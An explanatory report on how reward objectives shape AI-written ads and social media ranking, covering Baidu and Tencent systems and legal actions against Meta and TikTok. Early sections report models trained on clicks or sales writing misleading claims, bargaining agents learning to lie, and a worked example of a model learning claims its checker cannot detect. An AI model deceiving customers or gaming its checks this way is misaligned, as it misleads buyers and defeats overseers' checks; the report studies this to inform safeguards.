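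Another weakness is that the simulated audience included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described audience members by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language and misleading sales claims still rose, by averages of 19 and 18 percent respectively. The rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

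A simulated shopper also never receives the product, so it can't discover that a case advertised as silicone is made of something else, and the reward doesn't penalize false claims. Real click data have a similar flaw, because people click on an ad before they can find out whether it is true.

The automated judge seems reasonably reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. The gain in sales also appeared with real people, as 38 participants chose the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. The survey did not measure whether they believed the claims or would have minded if they were false.

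Larger models might behave differently, but AdLlama is about as small as the models El and Zou studied. A more serious limitation is that every model they trained learned from the audience's choices. Training another copy on randomly chosen versions would show how much of the change came from learning the audience's preferences and how much from the extra training itself.

Other experiments make their explanation more plausible. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that bargaining agents trained only to get good deals began to lie, although nothing in the reward favoured lying. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found harmful behaviour in models trained only to persuade and reduced it with safeguards.

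*The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) estimated how much attention a writer gives up by sticking to the facts. Strictly factual rewrites of political posts raised a model's prediction of attention by about 0.09 to 0.10 on three social networks, while attention-seeking rewrites raised it by 0.40 to 0.59. Nobody fact-checked the rewrites, so the attention-seeking ones were not necessarily false. Many of them added an enemy or a moral conflict to a neutral description.

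### Rewarding accuracy as well as clicks

Two systems at Baidu, the Chinese search company, include accuracy in the reward. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added one goal at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps.

| Goals in the reward | Correctness, relevance and compliance | Predicted conversions per showing |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.881 | 0.128% |
| The above, plus conversions | 0.658 | 0.450% |
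| The above, plus variety | 0.621 | 0.320% |
| The above, plus correctness, relevance and compliance | 0.935 | 0.184% |
| The same goals, with some penalties tied to exact words | 0.939 | 0.203% |

Rewarding a language model for conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the ad text much less accurate, relevant and compliant. Adding those qualities to the reward restored them but lost much of the gain in the predicted rate. Penalizing only the banned or overused words, instead of the whole text, then slightly improved both the text and the predicted rate.

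In use, 94 percent of RELATE's texts passed Baidu's compliance check, compared with 82.7 percent for the previous model, which Baidu had trained on successful ads and whose texts it corrected only after generation. RELATE also raised conversions by 9.19 percent over an older system, while the previous model raised them by 5.25 percent. As at DoorDash, a better method improved both measures, but the table shows that the conflict remained.

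Baidu's other system writes the longer descriptions under search ads. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactor*, use this reward:

reward = 1 × useful knowledge + 2 × consistency + 5 × predicted CTR

Consistency is 1 if the advertiser's landing page supports every claim and 0 if it doesn't. An unsupported claim that the checker detects therefore lowers the reward by 2 points, and it would have to raise the predicted CTR by 40 percentage points to offset this. The average predicted CTR was only about 12 percent, so a gain in predicted CTR could hardly ever offset the penalty.

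A model trained on the same reward as Interactor to write each description in one attempt passed the consistency test only 72.6 percent of the time. Interactor passed 87.2 percent of the time because the checker also explained what was wrong and the model could revise its draft. In one case, the checker objected to "free shipping" in an ad for electric pianos, and the model removed it. Extra attempts did not help without the explanations.

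The added accuracy barely lowered predicted CTR, which was 12.5 percent for the previous drafts and 12.4 percent for the final ones. CTOP's method passed only 63.4 percent of the time on this task, but Alibaba had designed it for shorter titles. In a live test, Interactor raised ad revenue by 0.74 percent, and the share of descriptions that human reviewers gave their top grade rose by 7 percentage points. Baidu has used Interactor for most of its search ad traffic since late May 2026.

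### Filters and penalties

A company can filter out false claims after the model writes the text, or penalise them during training. Suppose a checker compares the discount in a mattress ad with the shop's website but has no data on past prices. The penalty for a detected falsehood is 20 clicks per 1,000 showings.

| Claim | True? | Clicks | Does the checker object? | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
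| "20 percent off" | Yes | 30 | No | 30 |
| "70 percent off" | No | 45 | Yes | 25 |
| "Our lowest price ever" | No | 40 | No | 40 |

A model trained only on clicks learns to write false offers such as "70 percent off". A filter deletes those ads, but the model doesn't learn from the deletions and keeps writing more. The company discards most of the model's output, and any false ads the filter misses still appear.

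With the penalty, the model stops claiming 70 percent off and learns to write "Our lowest price ever", because the checker can't detect that this claim is false. A penalty therefore teaches a model to avoid detection as well as to avoid false claims. If the penalty were only 10 clicks, "70 percent off" would still score higher than the honest ad, 35 to 30.

This is why a separate filter is useful, provided the company does not use its verdicts in training. It protects less well if the company later trains the model on clicks from ads that passed the filter, because those ads include the falsehoods it missed.

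Baidu uses both methods. After Interactor writes a description, a filter with more than 100 rules and several models deletes 4.3 percent of texts about health and 2.7 percent of those about finance. On test data, 14.1 percent of the health descriptions failed the consistency test. Even if every text the filter deleted had failed this test, about 10 percent of health descriptions would fail it and still get past the filter. Some of them may be harmless, because the training checker, which used the same criteria, agreed with people only a little over 80 percent of the time. Baidu also reports that the filter caught every one of more than 10,000 texts that human reviewers had marked as unsuitable.

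The Chinese company Tencent instead makes compliance a condition for earning other rewards. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, describe a system that rewrites the words in video ads that Tencent has rejected. In the last stage of training, the reward is

0.1 × format + 5 × compliance + compliance × (0.4 × few edits + 0.5 × coherence)

Compliance is either 0 or 1. A text that breaks the rules can earn at most 0.1, so better writing cannot make up for a detected violation.

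The conflict still affected how much the model edited. When the team rewarded only format and compliance, 89.9 percent of the rewritten ads complied, but the model changed an average of 11.3 sentences in each. The final system changed an average of 7.5 sentences, and 85.5 percent of the ads complied. Advertisers adopted its rewrites 21 percent more often than those of a version trained without reinforcement learning.

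However, the model works from the ad's text and the rules it broke, without independent evidence about the product. It can therefore replace "the best cure for back pain" with wording that passes, even if the product does nothing for back pain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes penalising the reputation of AI agents that trade on online marketplaces, instead of changing the models. Google's limits on advertisers who attract persistent complaints work similarly. Such a penalty can reflect what customers discover after they click, but it doesn't protect the first people an ad deceives.

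## Courts and regulators: Meta in the United States and TikTok in the European Union

Baidu and Tencent chose to reward accurate or compliant advertising text. In 2026, American courts and the European Commission considered forcing changes on Meta and TikTok, whose platforms they believed were harming young people. An authority can make a platform change its ranking objective, for example by giving less weight to viewing time. It can also leave the objective alone and make the platform limit hours of use, hide like counts or show warnings. The American cases against Meta led to large payments and many changes of this second kind. The European Commission has gone further in principle, with its preliminary view that TikTok needs to adapt its recommender system.

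### New Mexico's verdict and order

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and in March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks of its platforms. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Meta could avoid this kind of liability without changing its ranking, by describing it more honestly.

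A second trial, without a jury, considered whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on August 6 that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He explains why in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

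Biedscheid found that features designed to increase engagement, including the recommendation algorithms, were harmful to teenagers. Arvind Narayanan, who had analysed Twitter's code in 2023, testified that Meta's recommendations maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. An internal Meta presentation from June 2023 said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

The same systems also recommend people to follow. In a 2019 internal test, teenagers made up 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to people it classed as "groomers". Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, even when an adult's interest is in little girls. An engagement objective that doesn't account for this danger treats that interest like any other.

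Narayanan listed other goals Meta could choose. It could optimise for education, give more weight to safety and well-being, or ask users more often what they value. It could also rely less on impulsive behaviour and measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments. Biedscheid agreed that maximising engagement and time spent "is not the only way such algorithms can be designed".

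The evidence of harm was less specific about ranking. Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had problems they would not have had without social media. Meta's experts replied that research had not definitively shown that social media causes such problems, but Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence.

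Even if Ward's estimate is right, it gives little idea of how much harm a different ranking objective would prevent. It covers all social media, and American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram. It also combines the effect of ranking with the effects of bullying, late-night messages and counts of likes.

### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

New Mexico asked for changes to Meta's algorithms, but Biedscheid granted none. He called the requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He also thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business and would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's free speech protections.

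Section 230, a federal law from 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of what other people post there. Biedscheid ruled that it did not protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the state objected to the design of the platforms and not to particular posts. But he declined to order changes to the algorithms, partly because of Section 230, since he thought such an order would directly alter how Meta displays users' posts.

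Biedscheid explained the difference with a comparison that Meta had suggested. In it, the platforms are a factory, the posts and ads are its product, and the harm to children is its pollution. A court can order a factory to clean up its pollution but should not close the factory or take over production. Ranking fits this comparison awkwardly because it determines what the factory produces and, according to the judge's findings, also causes some of the pollution.

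Biedscheid cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Treating ranking as a company's own speech makes it easier to sue the company over its ranking, but it also strengthens the company's argument that the First Amendment prevents a court from changing that ranking.

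Biedscheid therefore gave most attention to features that he considered further from content.

| Feature | What the order requires for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Ranking of posts and videos | No change |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent allows them |
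| Time on Facebook and Instagram | At most 90 hours a month in total |
| Recommending their accounts to adults they are not connected to | Forbidden |

The last rule does affect recommendations, but as a hard limit. It removes teenagers' accounts before the system ranks candidates for an unconnected adult, and leaves the scores of all other accounts unchanged. The rule also depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid concluded that a federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to ask young children for personal data, even to check their age.

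The time limit would cut the heaviest users' time on Facebook by more than a third. According to Meta's data, the top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month.

A limit on session length would not change which posts come first. If a teenager would otherwise watch 300 videos in order of their ranking scores, and the limit stops the session after 200, the teenager misses the 100 videos with the lowest scores. A harmful video that the formula places near the top still appears.

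Biedscheid also worried that if he restricted only Meta, users might move to its rivals without being any safer. YouTube, TikTok and other companies use autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations too, but they were not defendants. He thought legislators or government agencies should make rules on these features for the whole industry.

New Mexico had also asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid refused because this would have been like letting a factory's pollution monitor decide which pollutants to measure, how much of each was acceptable, and even whether the factory should make a different product. In the two-ad example, it would be like letting the monitor decide how much to penalize an ad when a user hides it. Biedscheid did not set such a penalty himself either.

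Of the $567 million, the order sets aside $420 million for treating harm, $90 million for screening and assessment, and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. Biedscheid allowed five years of spending instead of the 15 the state wanted, and reduced the total because other companies share responsibility. Meta must also show new teenage users a daily information screen for their first 30 days, on topics including "rabbit holes" of similar content and how to reset the algorithm.

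Nathaniel Lubin, who testified as an expert in the case, welcomed the ruling. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026), he notes that no court had previously found that a social media platform caused a public nuisance. But Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was disappointed that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations would stay, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

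Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) objects to the legal theory behind the case. It argues that the speaker of illegal speech is guilty, not the platform, and that states now call speech "product design" to get around Section 230. News From The States reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers Section 230 antiquated.

Reason's objection is strongest for ranking, since a feed harms people largely through what others have posted, and weaker for a notification that wakes a child at 2 am, whatever its content. Biedscheid made a similar distinction when he chose the remedies, although he had rejected Meta's defence.

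Legislators have tried to regulate feeds directly. New York's rules count a platform as addictive if personalised feeds account for at least 20 percent of user engagement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The state's law requires a parent's consent before such a platform shows these feeds to minors. California has passed similar restrictions, which Meta (2025) challenged in court as a violation of the First Amendment. These laws can replace an engagement ranking with a simpler order, such as newest first, but they don't specify how companies should weigh engagement against well-being when they do personalise a feed.

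### The settlement with the states

A larger case ended in a settlement on August 26, 2026, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. More than 50 state and territorial attorneys general had accused Meta of harming children with features that encourage compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change its platforms for teenagers, but admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge entered judgment the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

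Some of the settlement's terms depend on Meta's rivals. The table uses the summary in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the payment figures in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

| Term | Guaranteed | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the states | About $12.1 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |
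| Daily time limit, unless a parent lifts it | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block, unless a parent lifts it | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Non-personalised feed | Optional | Optional |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes the stricter daily limit as one hour per platform and two hours in total.

The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, a small cost for Meta at 0.6 percent of its 2025 revenue. That is four times the share of revenue that Meta's scam team was reportedly allowed to give up. New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, won two awards that total about $440 per resident, compared with at most about $60 in the places that settled.

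The extra payments and stricter limits address the competition problem that Biedscheid raised. Meta accepts tighter limits only if its rivals face them too, whether through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary commitments. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that a new competitor could undo this condition if it had at least 5 million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on its app for four months in a row.

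The optional feed comes closest to changing the ranking objective. According to the privacy group EPIC, teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, and parents can make it the default. Those who switch no longer see posts ordered by predicted engagement. Everyone else keeps Meta's usual ranking, and most people rarely use such controls. A chronological feed can also show more untrustworthy content, as it did in Facebook's 2020 experiment.

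Meta also has to answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. This should help when the main problem is delay, but Meta could meet the target by quickly rejecting valid reports.

### An auditor who cannot set the objective

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the settlement. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the choice of auditor. The auditor can question staff, examine systems and raw data, read internal documents, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

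The auditor could therefore find that the time limit fails for many teenagers and prompt Meta to fix it. But the auditor could not make Meta give less weight to comments or viewing time, because no term of the settlement sets those weights.

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed an independent check on Meta's statements. However, he told Bansal and Hendrix that states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents won't be able to judge the results for themselves. X published its weights without the data needed to see their effects. Meta's auditor can see such data, but the public probably can't.

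Béjar wants the settlement to require measurable reductions in harm. He argues that someone independent should measure what young people experience, because Meta's own figures are not enough. New features would then count as a success only if they reduced harm. Under the actual terms, Meta could introduce every feature correctly and still leave teenagers about as unhappy as before.

### Is the engagement system intact?

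Supporters of the settlement point to how much Meta has to change. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said that hiding like counts, muting notifications and letting teenagers turn off algorithmic feeds would reduce compulsive use and constant comparison with others. James Steyer of Common Sense Media saw the settlement as proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". The settlement also makes it harder for other companies to argue that such measures are impossible.

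Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said that Facebook and Instagram remain products "optimized for maximum engagement and profitability". Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law organisation thought the settlement relied too much on parents and left the default algorithms in place. The published terms support her point about the algorithms. They limit when and for how long teenagers can use the feed, but the system can still rank posts by predicted engagement during the permitted two hours.

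Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) replies to such complaints that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups. That is true, but this settlement could have gone further than a court could. *A view from DC*, from the privacy association IAPP, points out that free-speech law would prevent legislators from imposing some of the settlement's terms, while a company can accept them voluntarily. So Meta could have agreed to change its ranking objective without the legal problem that stopped Biedscheid. The states did not get that concession, either because they didn't press for it or because Meta refused.

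Meta may have less need for such an order if safety is good for business. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in another 2026 trial that protecting minors helps profit in the long run. Google did find that cutting poor search ads could increase its long-run profit.

Meta's internal documents show why the company might not act on this belief. A May 2020 presentation, which Biedscheid quotes, linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and, in turn, less time spent. If the benefits of protecting teenagers take years to appear, the very short experiments that Narayanan found to be common at Meta would measure the drop in use but end before the benefits appeared. Mosseri's testimony doesn't establish whether those benefits would outweigh the loss.

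### What European law asks of recommender systems

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators more direct power over ranking. All but the smallest platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. They must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. X published its weights, but the Act doesn't require platforms to do so.

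Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess serious risks from their services at least once a year, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, which the law says can include changing the recommender systems. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means using people's personal data to predict what they want.

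The disclosure duty does not change the ranking objective, and the non-profiling option changes it only for users who choose that option. The duty to reduce risks can affect the objective, because a company may have to change its ranking if other measures are not effective. But the law does not specify how much viewing a platform should give up to improve sleep or mental health. The company proposes an answer, and the European Commission decides whether it is good enough.

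### TikTok's formula and the Commission's finding

A leaked document from 2021 shows what such a change could involve at TikTok. The company's engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the system to non-technical staff. TikTok confirmed that it was genuine when the New York Times reported on it that December. It gives this simplified formula for a video's score:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

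This is a value model like those at Facebook and X, where E(playtime) is the expected viewing time and V stands for the weights. According to the document, TikTok's main aims were to keep users coming back and to increase the time they spent. The published formula did not give the values of the weights, and TikTok may have changed its system since then.

In this invented example, a like is worth 100 points, a comment 200 and a play 5. One video ends on a cliffhanger, and the other shows how to repair a bicycle.

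| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | P(play) | Expected viewing | Score at 1 point a second | Score at 0.5 points a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger | 3% | 1% | 90% | 40 seconds | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| Bicycle repair | 10% | 2% | 90% | 25 seconds | 43.5 | 31.0 |

Halving the value of viewing time would put the bicycle video first. Turning off infinite scroll would make people stop more often, but it would leave both scores unchanged, so TikTok would still show the cliffhanger first when they continued.

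On February 6, 2026, the European Commission said it had preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as part of this design. The Commission argues that some of these features encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot" by constantly rewarding them with new content.

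The Commission also criticised TikTok's risk assessment, saying that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A value model could include such signs. For example, TikTok could stop using minors' viewing time after midnight to infer which videos they like, so that late-night viewing would not shape later recommendations.

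The Commission considers TikTok's existing protections too weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The American settlement could have similar weaknesses, since it also relies heavily on time limits and parents. However, Meta's limits will apply by default and only a parent will be able to lift them, so teenagers should find them much harder to avoid.

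The Commission says TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service. It suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt "its recommender system". The last suggestion goes beyond anything in the American orders against Meta, but it is no more specific than the requests Biedscheid rejected as vague. TikTok could adapt the system by giving viewing time less weight, penalizing videos people regret watching, or showing more varied videos, and these changes could produce very different feeds.

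This vagueness can be acceptable at an early stage under European law because the company and the regulator can negotiate the details. TikTok rejected the findings and said it would challenge them. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision, or offer binding commitments to end the case. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine, with the same upper limit as in its case over Meta's scam ads. A decision or commitment would matter most for ranking if it specified a measure of harm and a level that TikTok must reach.

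### A measurable limit on housing ads

Meta had already accepted such a measure in an earlier American case about housing ads. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's ad system discriminated by race and sex when choosing who saw these ads, even if the advertiser had not asked for this. An ad ranking system can discriminate without anyone intending it. If men are slightly more likely to click on an ad, it scores higher for male viewers and wins more of the auctions to reach them.

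Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System to even out who sees housing ads. The system compares the people who have seen an ad with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and could have seen it. If the two groups differ too much, software trained by reinforcement learning changes how strongly the ad competes in later auctions, and the system then measures the audience again. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It says the software works from totals and does not receive the sex or estimated race of individual viewers.

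Suppose half of the eligible audience for an apartment ad are women, but women account for only 320 of its first 1,000 showings. The difference is 18 percentage points. For the difference to be no more than 10 points, women would need to account for at least 400 of every 1,000 showings.

The agreement required the difference to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of covered ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race, by the end of 2023. An outside reviewer checked the results, and a federal court supervised the agreement until June 2026.

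The authority changed how the auction orders ads, while neither the New Mexico order nor the settlement over teenagers changed how Meta orders posts. Meta still sought valuable ads, but it also had to meet a limit that it had not set alone. The target was objective and measurable, two qualities that Biedscheid found missing from New Mexico's requests. The change also faced fewer legal obstacles, because Meta had agreed to it and federal law already banned discrimination in housing ads.

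Because the target counts how many times an ad is shown, a platform could meet it by showing the ad less often to the group that sees it most, without reaching more people in the other group. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real ads. They found that it reduced the differences, but that advertisers paid more for each person reached.

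### Long experiments on users' welfare

Mental health is harder to measure than the make-up of an audience. *Better Feeds*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute in 2025, proposes that platforms study how their ranking affects people by withholding design changes from a randomly chosen group of users for a year or more, then comparing them with everyone else. Facebook made a similar comparison when it tested a feed with fewer quality terms, but the institute wants companies to measure harm to users as well as activity, and to publish the results.

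The proposals also address the ranking objective itself. Platforms would disclose the data and weights they use in ranking and the measures they use to judge their product teams. They would also offer a feed designed for long-term value to the user and make it the default for minors. Under Meta's settlement, by contrast, teenagers have to ask for a different feed, and the one they get has no personalisation.

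An experiment could make a vague request for a healthier algorithm measurable. Suppose 10 percent of teenagers with the current ranking say they lose sleep because of the app, and a new ranking would reduce this to 9 percent. By a standard statistical rule, researchers would need about 14,000 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If only 2 percent of users answer, as on the large platform that Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, the company would have to ask 700,000 teenagers in each group. Meta counted 195,453 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the state is too small for this test unless many more people respond.

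Researchers need even larger groups to detect changes in rare harms. Detecting a fall from 0.1 to 0.09 percent would take about 1.5 million answers from each group. Researchers could focus on the users most at risk or use evidence other than surveys, such as activity at 3 am. But like Facebook's A/B tests, these methods would still miss changes in what publishers and creators make.

With results like these, a regulator could propose a guardrail to protect users. For example, it could forbid any ranking change that raises the share of teenagers who lose sleep by more than half a percentage point, even if the change increases visits. An American court might still reject that rule on free-speech grounds, but it would have more difficulty calling it vague.
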